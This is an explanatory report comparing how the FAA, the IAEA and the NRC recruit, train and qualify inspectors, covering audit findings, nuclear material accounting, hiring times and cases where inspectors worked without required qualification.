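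Inspectors and managers also disagreed about how often the FAA turned down requests for training. Only 28% of inspectors thought they mostly got the technical training they requested, but FAA records showed that it approved about 90% of requests. The records left out courses that the FAA cancelled late. They may also have left out courses that inspectors wanted but never formally requested, because inspectors and their supervisors decide together what to ask for. More than half of inspectors said a lack of funds had made it harder to get training.

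The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, generally agreed with the information in the audit but objected to how the GAO had presented the survey. It wanted the answer "moderate extent" to count as positive, which would raise the proportion of inspectors who got the training they requested from 28% to 49%.

### Training from the companies that inspectors oversee

The aviation industry provided nearly half of the FAA's technical training in fiscal year 2004. Flight schools and other companies have aircraft, simulators and specialist knowledge that would be expensive for the FAA to maintain itself. The FAA paid for most of this training, but inspectors received about 17% of it in exchange for services.

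The main exchange was with airlines. Someone has to certify that airline pilots are properly trained before they can fly passengers, and in the early 1980s the FAA didn't have enough specialists to meet the demand. In 1982 it agreed to let some pilots at one airline do the certifying under FAA supervision. In return, the airline trained FAA inspectors in its aircraft or simulators without charge.

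By 2005 the FAA had similar agreements with 61 of 134 airlines. Training under these agreements made up nearly 30% of the technical training that air carrier operations inspectors received. Under other agreements with the FAA, 42 of about 50 private training centres trained the inspectors who oversaw them. These centres could also certify pilots on the FAA's behalf.

Under these arrangements, an inspector learns the procedures and equipment that a particular airline uses, and the airline doesn't have to wait for an FAA inspector each time it needs to certify a pilot. But the inspector depends on the airline for training while also enforcing the rules against it. An airline that disliked an inspector's findings could make the training less convenient, or an inspector could feel some obligation to be lenient.

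Federal ethics rules generally prevent officials from accepting gifts, including training, from companies they regulate. The FAA said this training wasn't a gift because the agency gave the airline's pilots authority to certify others in exchange. The inspector is just as dependent on the airline, even if this exchange satisfies the ethics rules.

In 1997 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General warned that the airline agreements might prevent the FAA from enforcing its safety rules. The FAA removed wording that could have limited its oversight and added wording to protect it. But several years later the GAO found no equivalent wording on enforcement in the training centre agreements. FAA officials said the omission was probably a mistake and promised to include the wording in future agreements, which left the existing ones unchanged.

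Some inspectors also received free training. FAA policy allowed this only if the training was necessary for the job, the inspector couldn't get the information elsewhere, and the agency's lawyers approved. Many regional officials didn't know the policy well, and two of the nine regions had accepted free training without always asking the lawyers. One of the two reported 57 cases, but the GAO could verify only 12 because the records were incomplete. An official in the other region said that the FAA's normal way of arranging training was often slow or difficult, so inspectors could sometimes get training only if it was free.

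The GAO reported no case in which free training led an inspector to go easy on a company. It recommended that the FAA make sure its staff understood the policy, monitor whether field offices followed it, and deal with any that didn't. The follow-up page for GAO (2005) lists this recommendation as implemented.

### Keeping track of what inspectors can do

In 2005 Flight Standards planned to create a team for each type of inspector to decide what training that type needed and keep the courses up to date. It expected to finish in 2008. But the GAO found in 2020 that the FAA was still not regularly checking whether its courses, taken together, taught inspectors everything they needed. The FAA reviewed individual courses every year, which can find outdated material but is unlikely to reveal that a course is missing.

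The FAA also had no overall picture of its inspectors' skills. Local managers judged whether their own staff could do the work. Headquarters could look up inspectors' job titles and completed courses, but couldn't tell from these how many were good at, for example, analysing data, a skill the FAA considered important for finding safety risks.

A Flight Standards official told the GAO that the service didn't keep an inventory of skills because it hired inspectors with the competencies they needed. This isn't very convincing, because Flight Standards assessed outside applicants only against the government's minimum qualifications, not the competencies it had set for each post. The minimum qualifications might show that someone is an experienced pilot, but they would be a poor test of whether the person can analyse an airline's safety data. Skills can also go out of date after hiring.

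New technology makes the problem worse. Flight Standards managers once found that inspectors couldn't properly inspect and certify agricultural businesses that used drones because they didn't know how to apply the rules, so the training division updated an existing course. The FAA generally waits until a new regulation is final before deciding whether inspectors need training on it, since the rule may change. As a result, inspectors may have to enforce a new rule before a course is ready, though they can get written guidance in the meantime.

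The GAO recommended in 2020 that the FAA regularly assess gaps in inspectors' skills across the whole organisation, and regularly assess all its training courses. The Department of Transportation agreed with both. The FAA had already started listing the most important competencies, beginning with engineers, and planned to have a list for inspectors by the end of fiscal year 2021. Flight Standards was reviewing its training for new inspectors, but had no plans to repeat the review or extend it to the specialist courses.

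The 2026 workforce plan suggests some progress. According to the FAA, its aviation safety organisation "regularly assesses the skills and competencies" it will need and compares employees' competencies with the requirements of their posts. The plan doesn't include any results, so it is hard to tell how much progress there has been. Supervisors still work out with each employee what training they need, much as they did when the GAO found that local judgements weren't enough.

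The FAA has also been losing inspectors faster than it replaces them. In fiscal year 2024, it hired 279 and lost 286. In fiscal year 2025, it planned to hire 442 but hired 338, while 424 left. If many of those leaving are experienced, the FAA will have fewer people who can train the 351 inspectors it plans to hire in fiscal year 2026, and those recruits could take longer to qualify.

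## How the IAEA trains a safeguards inspector

The IAEA hires inspectors in groups, usually once a year, and trains each group for about six months. Recruits study the agency's legal agreements, learn to use its equipment and to check a plant's accounts of its nuclear material, then practise at a working nuclear power plant. They carry out their first inspections with experienced inspectors and take courses on more complicated facilities over the next year or two. A country's government must also accept each inspector individually before they can inspect there.

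### Who the IAEA hires

New inspectors need a bachelor's degree and at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice for a mid-level professional post. The degree can be in physics, chemistry or engineering, but also in information analysis or international relations if the candidate specialised in something relevant to nuclear technology. Recruits must also pass a medical examination because the work may expose them to radiation.

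The requirements used to be stricter. In 2001 the same grade required at least six years in the nuclear field and some safeguards experience, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2001). An IAEA notice for the 2025 intake listed safeguards experience only as an asset. One possible reason is that inspectors now do more of their work at headquarters, analysing information about a country. The agency can still be selective, as about 250 people apply each year and it hires only 15 to 25, according to the IAEA article about inspectors' work.

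The IAEA fills several posts from a single vacancy notice, which it times to the start of the training. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 groups were all due to begin in February or March. For the 2026 group, the agency advertised in April 2025 and closed applications in June, almost nine months before the training began. Recruits had to be continuously available from March to August, so someone who couldn't start on time might have had to wait for the next group.

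The contract lasts 36 months, and training takes up the first six. If a recruit leaves when the contract ends, the IAEA gets at most two and a half years of inspections. The post also comes under the agency's rotation policy for professional staff, so an inspector can't count on a permanent job. But some stay much longer. Hilario Munyaradzi, one of the agency's trainers, worked in the field for eight and a half years and then spent five years training new inspectors.

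### The introductory course

The Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards lasted ten weeks in 2001. An IAEA article of April 2010 gives three months, but that includes the exercise at a nuclear plant, which was a separate course in 2001. The 2025 vacancy notice gives a length only for the whole "structured six-month training programme". The introductory course is presumably still part of that programme, but the IAEA doesn't seem to publish the course's current length.

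All recruits take the course, whatever their background, because the agency wants them to start with the same basic knowledge. One member of the 2010 class had worked for Indonesia's atomic energy agency for 20 years, most recently as a senior safety engineer, and still found much of the legal and technical material new. The 13 people in that class took written and oral tests.

Recruits study the law because an inspector's powers depend on the IAEA's agreement with each State. Most non-nuclear-weapon States have an agreement based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under this model, inspectors can't operate a plant's equipment or give orders to its staff. They have to ask the operator to move a fuel assembly, for example. The agency must normally announce a routine inspection a week ahead, or 24 hours ahead at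 certain facilities with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and it must name the inspectors. It can also make some routine inspections without notice.

Many States have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors into more places. Recruits have to know which rules apply where. For one question in the 2010 test, they had to choose the correct statements about the protocol.

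The equipment takes time to learn because inspectors use more than 100 types, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). Some instruments measure nuclear material without altering it, a technique called non-destructive assay. A handheld detector, for example, can estimate how enriched uranium is from the gamma rays it gives off. For a more precise measurement, inspectors send a small sample to a laboratory for chemical analysis.

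Seals and cameras help inspectors establish what happened to the material while they were away. The traditional metal seal can't be reopened without leaving evidence. The inspector threads a wire through the lid of a container, joins the ends inside a small metal base and snaps on a cap. The cap and base have unique markings on the inside. On a later visit, an inspector checks the wire for damage, cuts it and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff check that it is the original. The IAEA has developed a newer seal that inspectors can check on the spot by comparing it with earlier photographs. It planned to use this seal more widely from 2023, so inspectors trained on the old one would have had to learn a new procedure.

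The course ends with an exercise at a working nuclear power plant. In the 2001 version, recruits audited the plant's records, verified fresh and spent fuel, practised with seals and cameras, and wrote everything up as they would after a real inspection.

### Comparing the accounts with the material

The main skill recruits learn is *nuclear material accounting*, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator divides a plant into *material balance areas*, zones where it can measure what enters, what leaves and what remains. The *book inventory* is the amount of material that should be in a zone. To calculate it, the operator takes the amount found at the last stocktaking, adds what has come in since and subtracts what has gone out. The *physical inventory* is the amount the operator finds by measuring. The difference between the two is called *material unaccounted for*.

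Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4%, meaning 4% of it is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. These invented figures show its accounts for a year.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Found at the last stocktaking | 20,000 |
| Received during the year | +100,000 |
| Shipped as fuel | −98,000 |
| Measured waste removed | −500 |
| **Book inventory** | **21,500** |
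| **Physical inventory at this stocktaking** | **21,380** |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **120** |

The missing 120 kg of uranium would contain 4.8 kg of uranium-235. To judge whether that matters, inspectors compare it with the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. *Safeguards Implementation* (Zahradnik, 2011), a set of slides from the introductory course, gives this as 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The factory's shortfall is about 6% of that.

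The uranium may not be missing. If the factory's scales overstated its deliveries by just 0.1%, that error would account for 100 of the 120 kg. This is why the IAEA has to report the limits of accuracy along with the amount of material unaccounted for. But if the stocktaking had found only 19,500 kg, the shortfall would be 2,000 kg of uranium, containing 80 kg of uranium-235. That is more than a significant quantity, and much harder to explain by errors in the scales.

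Inspectors have to check more than the operator's arithmetic, because a dishonest operator could make the figures balance. Suppose the factory secretly removed 2,000 kg and recorded it as a shipment to a customer. The book inventory and the physical inventory would both fall by 2,000 kg, so the material unaccounted for would still be 120 kg. An inspector might catch this by comparing the factory's records with the customer's. The factory could also empty some of the drums and refill them with something else. Counting the drums wouldn't reveal this, so inspectors also measure the contents of a random sample.

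The IAEA sets a goal for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based partly on how long it would take to turn the diverted material into a weapon. In the basic scheme on Zahradnik's slides, the goal is a year for the factory's uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit more often where the material is easier to turn into a weapon.

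Uranium is easier to account for at a nuclear power plant, where the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count and identify. At a fuel factory, much of the uranium is loose powder or partly made fuel, so inspectors rely more on measuring it. The introductory exercise therefore gives recruits practice at one of the easier kinds of facility.

### First inspections and later courses

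Inspectors one grade higher mentor new recruits and give them "targeted on-the-job training and guidance", according to another IAEA vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P4)*.

New inspectors then take further courses on the more complicated facilities, which the 2001 curriculum required "within a year or two". Those courses covered fuel factories, other plants that handle loose material, and more advanced measurement, with some of the measurement training at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. An inspection of a nuclear power plant takes four to ten hours, while one at a fuel factory may take a week. At a large facility, the annual check of the whole inventory can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks. A recruit would find it hard to learn all this in six months of mostly introductory training.

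The IAEA also teaches inspectors to look for things a State hasn't declared. It began to emphasise this more after the 1991 Gulf War, when it learned how much Iraq had hidden. Zahradnik's slides include two maps of Tuwaitha, an Iraqi nuclear site. One shows the activities Iraq had declared before 1991, at two reactors and a fuel laboratory, and the other shows secret work on enrichment, uranium metal and weapon design at the same site. Inspectors could have checked the declared uranium perfectly and still missed the weapons programme in the buildings nearby.

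By 2001 the agency had added several courses to deal with this problem. One taught inspectors which equipment and materials might indicate a secret programme, and another trained them to notice, remember and interpret what they saw as they walked around. Inspectors also practised taking swipe samples. The laboratories that analyse the samples can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, so inspectors presumably have to be careful not to contaminate them.

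A four-day workshop taught staff to combine inspection results with other information into an assessment of a whole country. New inspectors can later become country officers, who coordinate these assessments, or facility officers, who are responsible for safeguards at a particular site. Both roles require further training and mentoring.

These details come from a 25-year-old curriculum, and the IAEA has probably changed many of the courses since. In 2001 it was already moving to what it called a systematic approach to training, which meant identifying the skills the job requires, designing training to teach them, and evaluating the results. That should make it possible to tell which courses help inspectors do the job, but the *Bulletin* article didn't include any results.

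### Acceptance by each State

Each State has a say in which IAEA inspectors it receives, through a process called designation, whereas NRC and FAA inspectors don't need the consent of the companies they inspect. Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 model, the Director General sends the State a proposal that includes the person's qualifications, nationality and grade, and the State has 30 days to reply.

Under the model agreement, the Director General can designate only inspectors whom the State has accepted, so silence doesn't count as consent. A State that misses the deadline breaks the agreement but can still delay an inspector's first visit. Actual agreements follow the model closely. East Germany's, published in its official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), had the same procedure and 30-day limit.

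A State can refuse an inspector when the IAEA proposes them, or object later, even after years of inspections. The model agreement doesn't require the State to give a reason. In either case, the IAEA must propose someone else. If a State's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 member countries that oversee the agency's work. The Board then considers "appropriate action".

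The Board can respond by calling on the State to do whatever is essential and urgent for verification, even while the two sides are still arguing over the agreement. If the IAEA can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, the Board can formally report this. But it can't make a State accept a particular inspector, so a State could reject the people who know its facilities best, and their replacements would have to learn them from scratch.

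When a new agreement comes into force, the IAEA and the State are supposed to complete the first inspector designations within 30 days if possible. If they can't, the agency can designate inspectors temporarily so that the initial inspections can go ahead.

The Additional Protocol makes this easier. States agree to accept the IAEA's designations and to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Under INFCIRC/153 alone, the State only has to issue visas "as quickly as possible". The protocol supplements a safeguards agreement, so a State presumably keeps the right to object to an individual inspector.

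Designation needn't lengthen training, because the model agreement doesn't require the IAEA to wait until recruits finish before proposing them. But a fully trained inspector may be able to work in only some of the countries in a region, so the agency benefits from having more inspectors available than it regularly sends out. At the end of 2008, it had 246 approved inspectors in the divisions that carry out inspections and could also use 108 professional staff from elsewhere in the department.

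### The traineeship

The IAEA also runs a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, mainly from developing countries. It started in 1983 to increase the number of people who could qualify for safeguards jobs at the IAEA or with their own governments. Trainees don't become inspectors when they finish.

The IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* offers up to nine places and lasts about eight months, from 1 February. An undated IAEA web page, *Safeguards training*, gives ten months, so the programme's length has probably varied. Applicants need a first degree in science or engineering, and preferably two years of work or further study. Governments nominate candidates, and the agency prefers people from countries with few IAEA staff or little nuclear industry.

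Trainees study more basic science than new inspectors do, including nuclear physics, how reactors work and radiation protection. They also get an introduction to safeguards and visit nuclear facilities. They live mainly in Vienna and receive a stipend of about €2,050 a month, after a larger first payment.

Both the trainee and the nominating government must acknowledge in writing that the traineeship doesn't guarantee a job. Former trainees can apply for IAEA posts, but they compete with everyone else. A recent graduate might also need a few more years of work first, since the inspector posts require five years of experience. So the traineeship can eventually widen the pool of applicants, but it can't do much to fill a sudden shortage of inspectors.

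### When a new inspector can work alone

The IAEA doesn't appear to publish how long new inspectors take, on average, to start working independently. Its article on inspectors' work comes closest, but it doesn't specify how many supervised assignments they need first or who decides that they are ready.

A recruit who started in March 2026 would have finished initial training at the end of August. Inspectors average only four to five days a month in the field, so even a few supervised inspections could take much of the autumn. A reasonable guess is that new inspectors can do simpler inspections without supervision eight to twelve months after their first day.

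Full qualification probably takes longer, because an inspector who can work unsupervised at a power plant may not yet have taken the courses for fuel factories and other complicated facilities. If those courses still come a year or two after the initial training, an inspector would need about 18 to 30 months to be ready for every kind of inspection. That estimate relies on the 2001 curriculum, and the IAEA doesn't seem to have a single final certification like the NRC's to mark that point.

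## How long qualification takes, from vacancy to independent work

The FAA aims to train an inspector in about a year, and the NRC allows two. An IAEA inspector probably needs 18 to 30 months to be ready for every kind of facility. These periods start on the inspector's first day at work, so they leave out the months of hiring and the years that many recruits spent learning the industry at someone else's expense.

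In the table, a "rule" is something an agency requires or describes as its standard practice, and an "estimate" comes from an official. "Measured" figures come from an agency's own data. "Inferred" figures are calculated from published dates or numbers, so they are less reliable.

| Stage | NRC resident inspector | FAA Flight Standards inspector | IAEA safeguards inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required prior experience | None for some recruits (rule); residents' median is 4.0 years of outside nuclear work (measured) | Certificates or extensive experience, depending on specialty (rule) | A degree and five years of relevant work (rule) |
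| Time to hire | 137 days in 2024 (measured) | Over six months if the post counts as "hard to fill" (rule) | Ten or eleven months (inferred) |
| Classroom training | Four compulsory courses (rule) | About 616 hours, some of it online (rule) | Most of a six-month programme (rule) |
| Supervised practice | "Several months" before a posting, then more as an apprentice (estimate) | Up to eight months, including leave and waiting (inferred) | First assignments, with a mentor for the first year (rule) |
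| First limited-scope work alone | After about five and a half months (inferred) | Not before the credential (rule), at about a year (estimate) | After 8 to 12 months (inferred) |
| Full qualification | Within 24 months (rule); average not published | After about a year (estimate) | After 18 to 30 months (inferred) |
| Legal authorisation | Certification by a regional administrator or director (rule) | Credential issued by a manager (rule) | Acceptance by each State, which has 30 days to reply (rule) |

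### Hiring

The NRC took an average of 159 days to hire someone in 2023 and 137 days in 2024, as Jennifer Golder, the NRC's chief human capital officer, told the commissioners in June 2025. The target for federal agencies is 80 days. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) gives 148 days for fiscal year 2023, when the rest of the government averaged 101. The NRC's average had risen from 118 days in 2021 to 192 in 2022, so one year's drop is weak evidence of a lasting improvement.

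These figures cover the time from when a manager identifies a post to fill, a little before the vacancy opens, to the recruit's first day. The security clearance process begins only after the applicant accepts an offer, so it can't overlap with the earlier steps. It's hard to tell how much time it adds, because the NRC had recorded the date it sent the paperwork to its security staff in only 52% of cases. The NRC had no overall hiring time for nearly 35% of external hires.

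The auditors blamed slow hiring on a cumbersome process and overloaded personnel staff. One personnel specialist told them it can take two years to get used to "the NRC way", which is as long as the agency gives an inspector to qualify. Slow hiring also gives other employers time to make an offer. In fiscal year 2023, the NRC hired 281 people from outside, while 161 candidates turned the agency down. Some may have tired of waiting, but the NRC had no useful notes on the reasons for half of them.

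Since then, the NRC has automated some of its screening, stopped using panels to rate applicants and simplified its security clearances. In 2025 it made offers to new senior residents in under 45 days. That is encouraging, but the clearance and any notice period still come after the offer.

The FAA's average time to hire is harder to establish. The FAA calls a post hard to fill if filling it takes more than six months from when the agency identifies and approves the vacancy, so some of its posts take longer to fill than the NRC's average. It offers $25,000 to operations inspectors who take jobs in certain hard-to-fill locations and agree to stay for three years. In fiscal year 2025 it got permission to hire inspectors "on the spot", which should shorten the process. Medical checks probably add little time for pilots who are still flying commercially, since they should already have the medical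 certificate.

The IAEA probably takes longest. Its 2026 group was due to start training ten or eleven months after the agency advertised the posts. Recruits had to pass a medical examination during that time, but much of the delay probably comes from the fixed date of the annual course, because someone who passed every check by October would still have had to wait until spring.

### The NRC's 28.5 months

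In 2024, the NRC took an average of 137 days, or about four and a half months, to hire someone. A trainee then has 24 months to qualify, which makes about 28.5 months from vacancy to full qualification. The total would be just over 29 months at the 2023 average hiring time, and between 26 and 27 months at the federal hiring target.

Meeting the target would therefore save nearly two months, slightly more than the 1.7 months that trainees in the NRC's pilot of competency-based training saved on the way to basic qualification. Hiring takes up an even larger share of the wait for the earlier milestone, when a new resident can work alone at a plant. If reaching it takes about five and a half months of training, the resident gets there about ten months after the vacancy, and almost half of that time is spent on hiring.

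The 28.5-month figure is the average time to hire plus the maximum training time the rules allow. The hiring average covers the whole agency, including its lawyers and administrators, so it may be wrong for inspectors.

The 24-month limit applies to all 17 specialist qualifications in the NRC's manual, from fire protection to cybersecurity, so it must be long enough for the slowest. A former reactor operator has the same deadline as a new graduate, even though equivalency credit lets the operator skip parts of the programme.

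In November 2002, resident inspectors had spent an average of 3.90 years in the resident programme, including 3.14 years since qualifying, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*. This suggests that they qualified about nine months after joining, on average. The figure ranged from around three months in one region to fourteen in another, perhaps because some regions trained people more fully before sending them to a plant.

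The average qualification time was probably longer than nine months. Some residents were still training, so the average counted only part of their training time. Others may have done some of their training in a different NRC job, since residents had spent an average of two and a half years elsewhere in the agency. The NRC has also changed its training since 2002. Its regional offices still report data on residents' experience at least once a year, in spreadsheets that the NRC keeps private.

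An agency can avoid some of the delay by hiring a replacement before the current inspector leaves. In 2002 the NRC was considering an overlap of up to a year. At today's pace, a new recruit could reach unsupervised work in that time but might not qualify fully. The NRC would also have to know in advance who was going to leave. It had expected three resident inspectors to move that year, but 35 did.

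In 2025, seven resident offices still fell below 90% of their intended staffing, although the NRC said this was an improvement on previous years.

### Counting earlier experience

The FAA has the shortest qualification time, but it hires people who have already spent years flying or repairing aircraft. The table below includes those earlier years. The FAA figure is calculated for someone who joins at 46, the average age in its aviation safety organisation, and is assumed to have started work at 22.

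| Recruit | Experience before hiring | Qualification time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, straight from college | None | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| NRC, with the median resident's outside experience | 4 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 6 years |
| IAEA, with the minimum experience | 5 years | 1.5 to 2.5 years | 6.5 to 7.5 years |
| FAA, at the average hiring age | About 24 years | About 1 year | About 25 years |

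When training before hiring is included, the FAA goes from the quickest to the slowest at qualifying inspectors. Airlines, repair shops, the armed forces and the recruits themselves paid for most of what an FAA inspector knows on the first day. A regulator that copied the FAA's one-year programme but hired new graduates would leave out most of the training.

The 25-year figure overstates how much experience the job needs. A mechanic probably learns less in the twentieth year than in the second, and the average age partly reflects when in their careers people want a government job. The comparison also uses an average for the FAA but a minimum for the IAEA, whose typical recruit may have well over five years' experience. But even if an FAA inspector needed only six years in aviation first, the total would be longer than for the median NRC resident.

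The NRC's own recruits have varied widely in experience. In 2002 its new residents had an average of about 12 years' nuclear experience from elsewhere, and only three of the 15 had less than three years. A later NRC analysis found that the median for all residents had fallen from 10.4 years to 4.0. The agency now has to teach recruits more of the job, so they may need longer than the 2002 figure of nine months.

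Experience shortens the training only partly, because the FAA and the IAEA require even veterans to take their introductory courses. An experienced recruit needs at least several months to learn how to inspect, and about a year at the FAA or IAEA before working alone.

### Learning and waiting

Trainee inspectors spend some of the time between hiring and qualification waiting for a course, a mentor or the right event at a plant. None of the three agencies publishes a breakdown of this time, but some of the waits are visible in how they organise training.

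Courses take up less than a third of the FAA's one-year target, and the agency's figures don't divide the rest into supervised practice, leave and waiting. Trainees would presumably finish sooner if every course and practice inspection were available as soon as they were ready, but it is hard to tell how much sooner.

On the NRC's older route, a trainee who doesn't get a place on a basic course may have to postpone later courses. The newer route avoids some of these delays because the NRC kept time-consuming classes to a minimum in the first phase. Trainees in the pilot may have saved time because they learned faster in plants, or because they spent less time waiting for classes.

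Some waits depend on the reactor's refuelling schedule. If a plant refuels every two years, an apprentice who arrives just after a shutdown, with 18 months left to qualify, could reach the deadline before the next shutdown. The NRC doesn't delay qualification for this, so some apprentices will qualify without having seen refuelling at their own plant.

The final board adds a smaller delay, because even an apprentice who is ready has to wait a month or more after receiving the scenarios.

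Much of the wait for IAEA recruits comes before they start work, so it counts towards time to hire. After the initial training, their progress depends on how often inspectors travel. Inspectors average four or five days a month in the field, so a recruit who needed ten days of supervised inspections would take at least two months to complete them.

Government shutdowns can also hold up training. In 2025 the NRC rated itself yellow, between green and red, on its measure of fully qualified inspectors and examiners. It blamed the late-2025 shutdown and expected the rating to recover in 2026.

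The NRC may soon be able to work out how much of a two-year qualification its trainees spend training rather than waiting, by comparing their training hours with the dates they complete each requirement. It already records the dates. Matthew Meyer, a senior adviser, told the commissioners in 2025 that the NRC was also introducing codes to track the hours staff spend on qualification training, separately from refresher courses and other training.

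## Ways to shorten qualification, and cases of unqualified inspectors

An agency that needs inspectors sooner can give recruits credit for earlier work, qualify existing inspectors for part of a new field, or let unqualified experts help a qualified inspector. The NRC does all three, with a safeguard for each. But both the NRC and the FAA have had staff working without training that their own rules seemed to require. None of the investigations linked this to an accident, but at the NRC, qualified inspectors later found violations that unqualified ones may have missed.

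Agencies have good reason to want to shorten qualification. NRC inspectors who check how companies control and account for nuclear material can need more than two years to qualify. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) reports that in 2021 the Inspector General was concerned that the NRC had so few of these inspectors and found that it had no plan for qualifying more quickly.

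### Credit for earlier work

Equivalency credit usually covers only part of the training, but similar credit can replace a whole programme. The NRC office that licenses reactors can qualify licence reviewers and similar specialists, but not resident inspectors, "based on previous experience", with no further training. A branch chief reviews what the person knows and writes a memo recommending qualification, which a division director must approve.

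For earlier experience to count toward qualification, someone has to check it and record why it counts. For example, the NRC's training journal for spent-fuel storage inspectors includes a form for justifying equivalency credit. Similarly, when an FAA inspector changes jobs within the agency, the new manager must compare the inspector's past courses and on-the-job training with what the new post requires, then arrange any missing training.

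A manager who is short of staff has a reason to be generous with credit, which is presumably why the NRC wants a more senior manager to approve the memo.

### Partial qualification

Nuclear plants keep used fuel in pools of water. As the pools fill, the plants move some of it in batches into dry casks on a concrete pad. Resident inspectors know the plant well, but cask storage has its own regulations, certificates and technical limits.

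In 2020 an NRC working group proposed a "partial qualification" for inspectors who were already fully qualified for reactors. They would take a shorter programme of courses, study and on-the-job training, focused on what was new to them, such as choosing which fuel to load, lifting heavy loads, checking welds and drying the canisters (Pearson, 2020, *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspection Program Enhancement Initiative Assessment and Recommendations*).

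In return, partly qualified inspectors could inspect only routine loading and monitoring. To inspect the construction of a storage site or the tests before its first loading, they would need more training, in subjects such as concrete construction and radiation protection. This limit is fairly easy to enforce, because a manager can tell from the type of inspection whether a partly qualified inspector may do it.

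Some NRC staff thought the agency could reduce the training further. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted resident inspectors to do the routine inspections. The NRC received two letters from members of Congress who opposed reducing the overall inspection effort.

The NRC accepted the proposal and began using it in January 2021. It first put the requirements in an appendix to its chapter on storage inspections, then removed the appendix in 2024. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2690* (2026) now refers reactor inspectors to the storage inspectors' training journal, which includes requirements for them. The shortcut therefore still seems to be available, though the courses may have changed. The NRC doesn't appear to have published how much time it saves.

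### Experts who never qualify

Only qualified inspectors may carry out the NRC's safety inspections of spent-fuel storage, but they can get help from specialists who aren't qualified. An inspector who doesn't understand the calculations for a crane, for instance, could ask an engineer at headquarters.

If a question takes less than four hours, the inspector and the specialist can arrange the specialist's help themselves. If it takes between four and eight hours, the specialist's branch chief has to agree. If an inspection team needs a specialist for longer, possibly for the whole inspection, the inspector's branch chief sends the request to a branch chief at headquarters. Two division directors must also approve support for more than 16 hours.

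These approvals mostly protect the specialists' time. The inspector's own office protects the quality of the inspection by writing and approving the resulting documents, while the specialist only advises. The inspector still has to know enough to ask the right question and understand the answer. An agency could therefore use experts to fill gaps in its inspectors' knowledge, but it would still need qualified inspectors to lead the work.

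### Unqualified inspectors in Region II

From 2012 to 2020, the NRC's Region II let resident inspectors inspect cask storage without the proper qualification, according to *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Region II's Inspections* (2023), a report by the agency's Inspector General. The region covers the southeastern United States and has 16 plants with cask storage. It used its one qualified inspector when a plant loaded casks for the first time, and residents for later loadings.

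The NRC had known about the risk since at least 2011, when its Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Safety* found that it had no agency-wide training programme for these inspectors and warned that inspections could be inadequate. Region II responded in 2013 with a rule requiring resident inspectors to be qualified for the storage work they inspected. It also drafted a letter for granting them interim or partial qualification based on their earlier experience and training. But it didn't enforce the rule, and it never finished or used the letter.

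Some of the residents were uneasy about their first few inspections because they didn't know enough. One described "a steep learning curve", and another found the written procedure too general to follow without extra training. Two felt proficient after a few inspections.

Region II's managers knew that their approach differed from national policy but believed it met the policy's intent. Several senior officials at headquarters told the Inspector General that they hadn't known the residents were unqualified. One of them thought the residents had interim qualification, which lets staff work independently in areas where they have finished the training. The region could lawfully have granted interim qualification, but only after its managers had checked what each resident knew and approved the qualification in writing.

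The residents also spent very little time on these inspections. They recorded 231 hours on 14 rounds of cask loading in 2018, about 17 per round, and 273 hours on 12 rounds in 2019, about 23 per round. The NRC's procedure gave a planning estimate of 100 hours. The NRC expects some inspections to take much more or less time than estimated, but its top operations official doubted that the residents could have met all the requirements. One resident had been alone at the plant and had to inspect the reactor as well.

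### Lapsed flight training at the FAA

FAA operations inspectors fly with pilots to check that the pilots can handle an aircraft safely. In the 1980s, inspectors who did these flight checks had to take flight training every six months to stay qualified. GAO's *Aviation Training* (1989) reported that 495 of the 786 inspectors assigned to flight checks (63%) hadn't received this training in the last six months of 1988.

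Unlike the NRC residents, these inspectors had been qualified and then let their training lapse. The FAA often waived the training requirement, and many of the inspectors continued to do flight checks. GAO didn't count these checks, because the FAA kept the records by hand at 90 district offices. An airline whose pilots missed the same training could be fined or lose its certificate.

The FAA had assigned almost all its operations inspectors to flight checks, including some who did few or none in a year. It couldn't find enough training for them all. Some airlines that used to train inspectors now needed their simulators and aircraft for their own new pilots.

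The FAA's Southwest Region sensibly assigned its flight checks to fewer inspectors. It moved those who had done three or fewer checks in the past year to other work. It gave the checks on jet aircraft to 25 inspectors, so the other 31 no longer needed the expensive training. The region didn't plan to do fewer inspections, and some inspectors would travel to neighbouring districts to do flight checks. GAO recommended that the FAA work out how many inspectors it needed for flight checks and train those. The FAA agreed that inspectors doing the checks should be fully qualified.

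### The FAA whistleblower case

Before pilots start flying a new model of aircraft, a small FAA board decides what training they need and tests some of the first pilots. Those who pass get a *type rating*, which permits them to fly that model. Some of them later test other pilots, so they could pass on a mistake made by the board.

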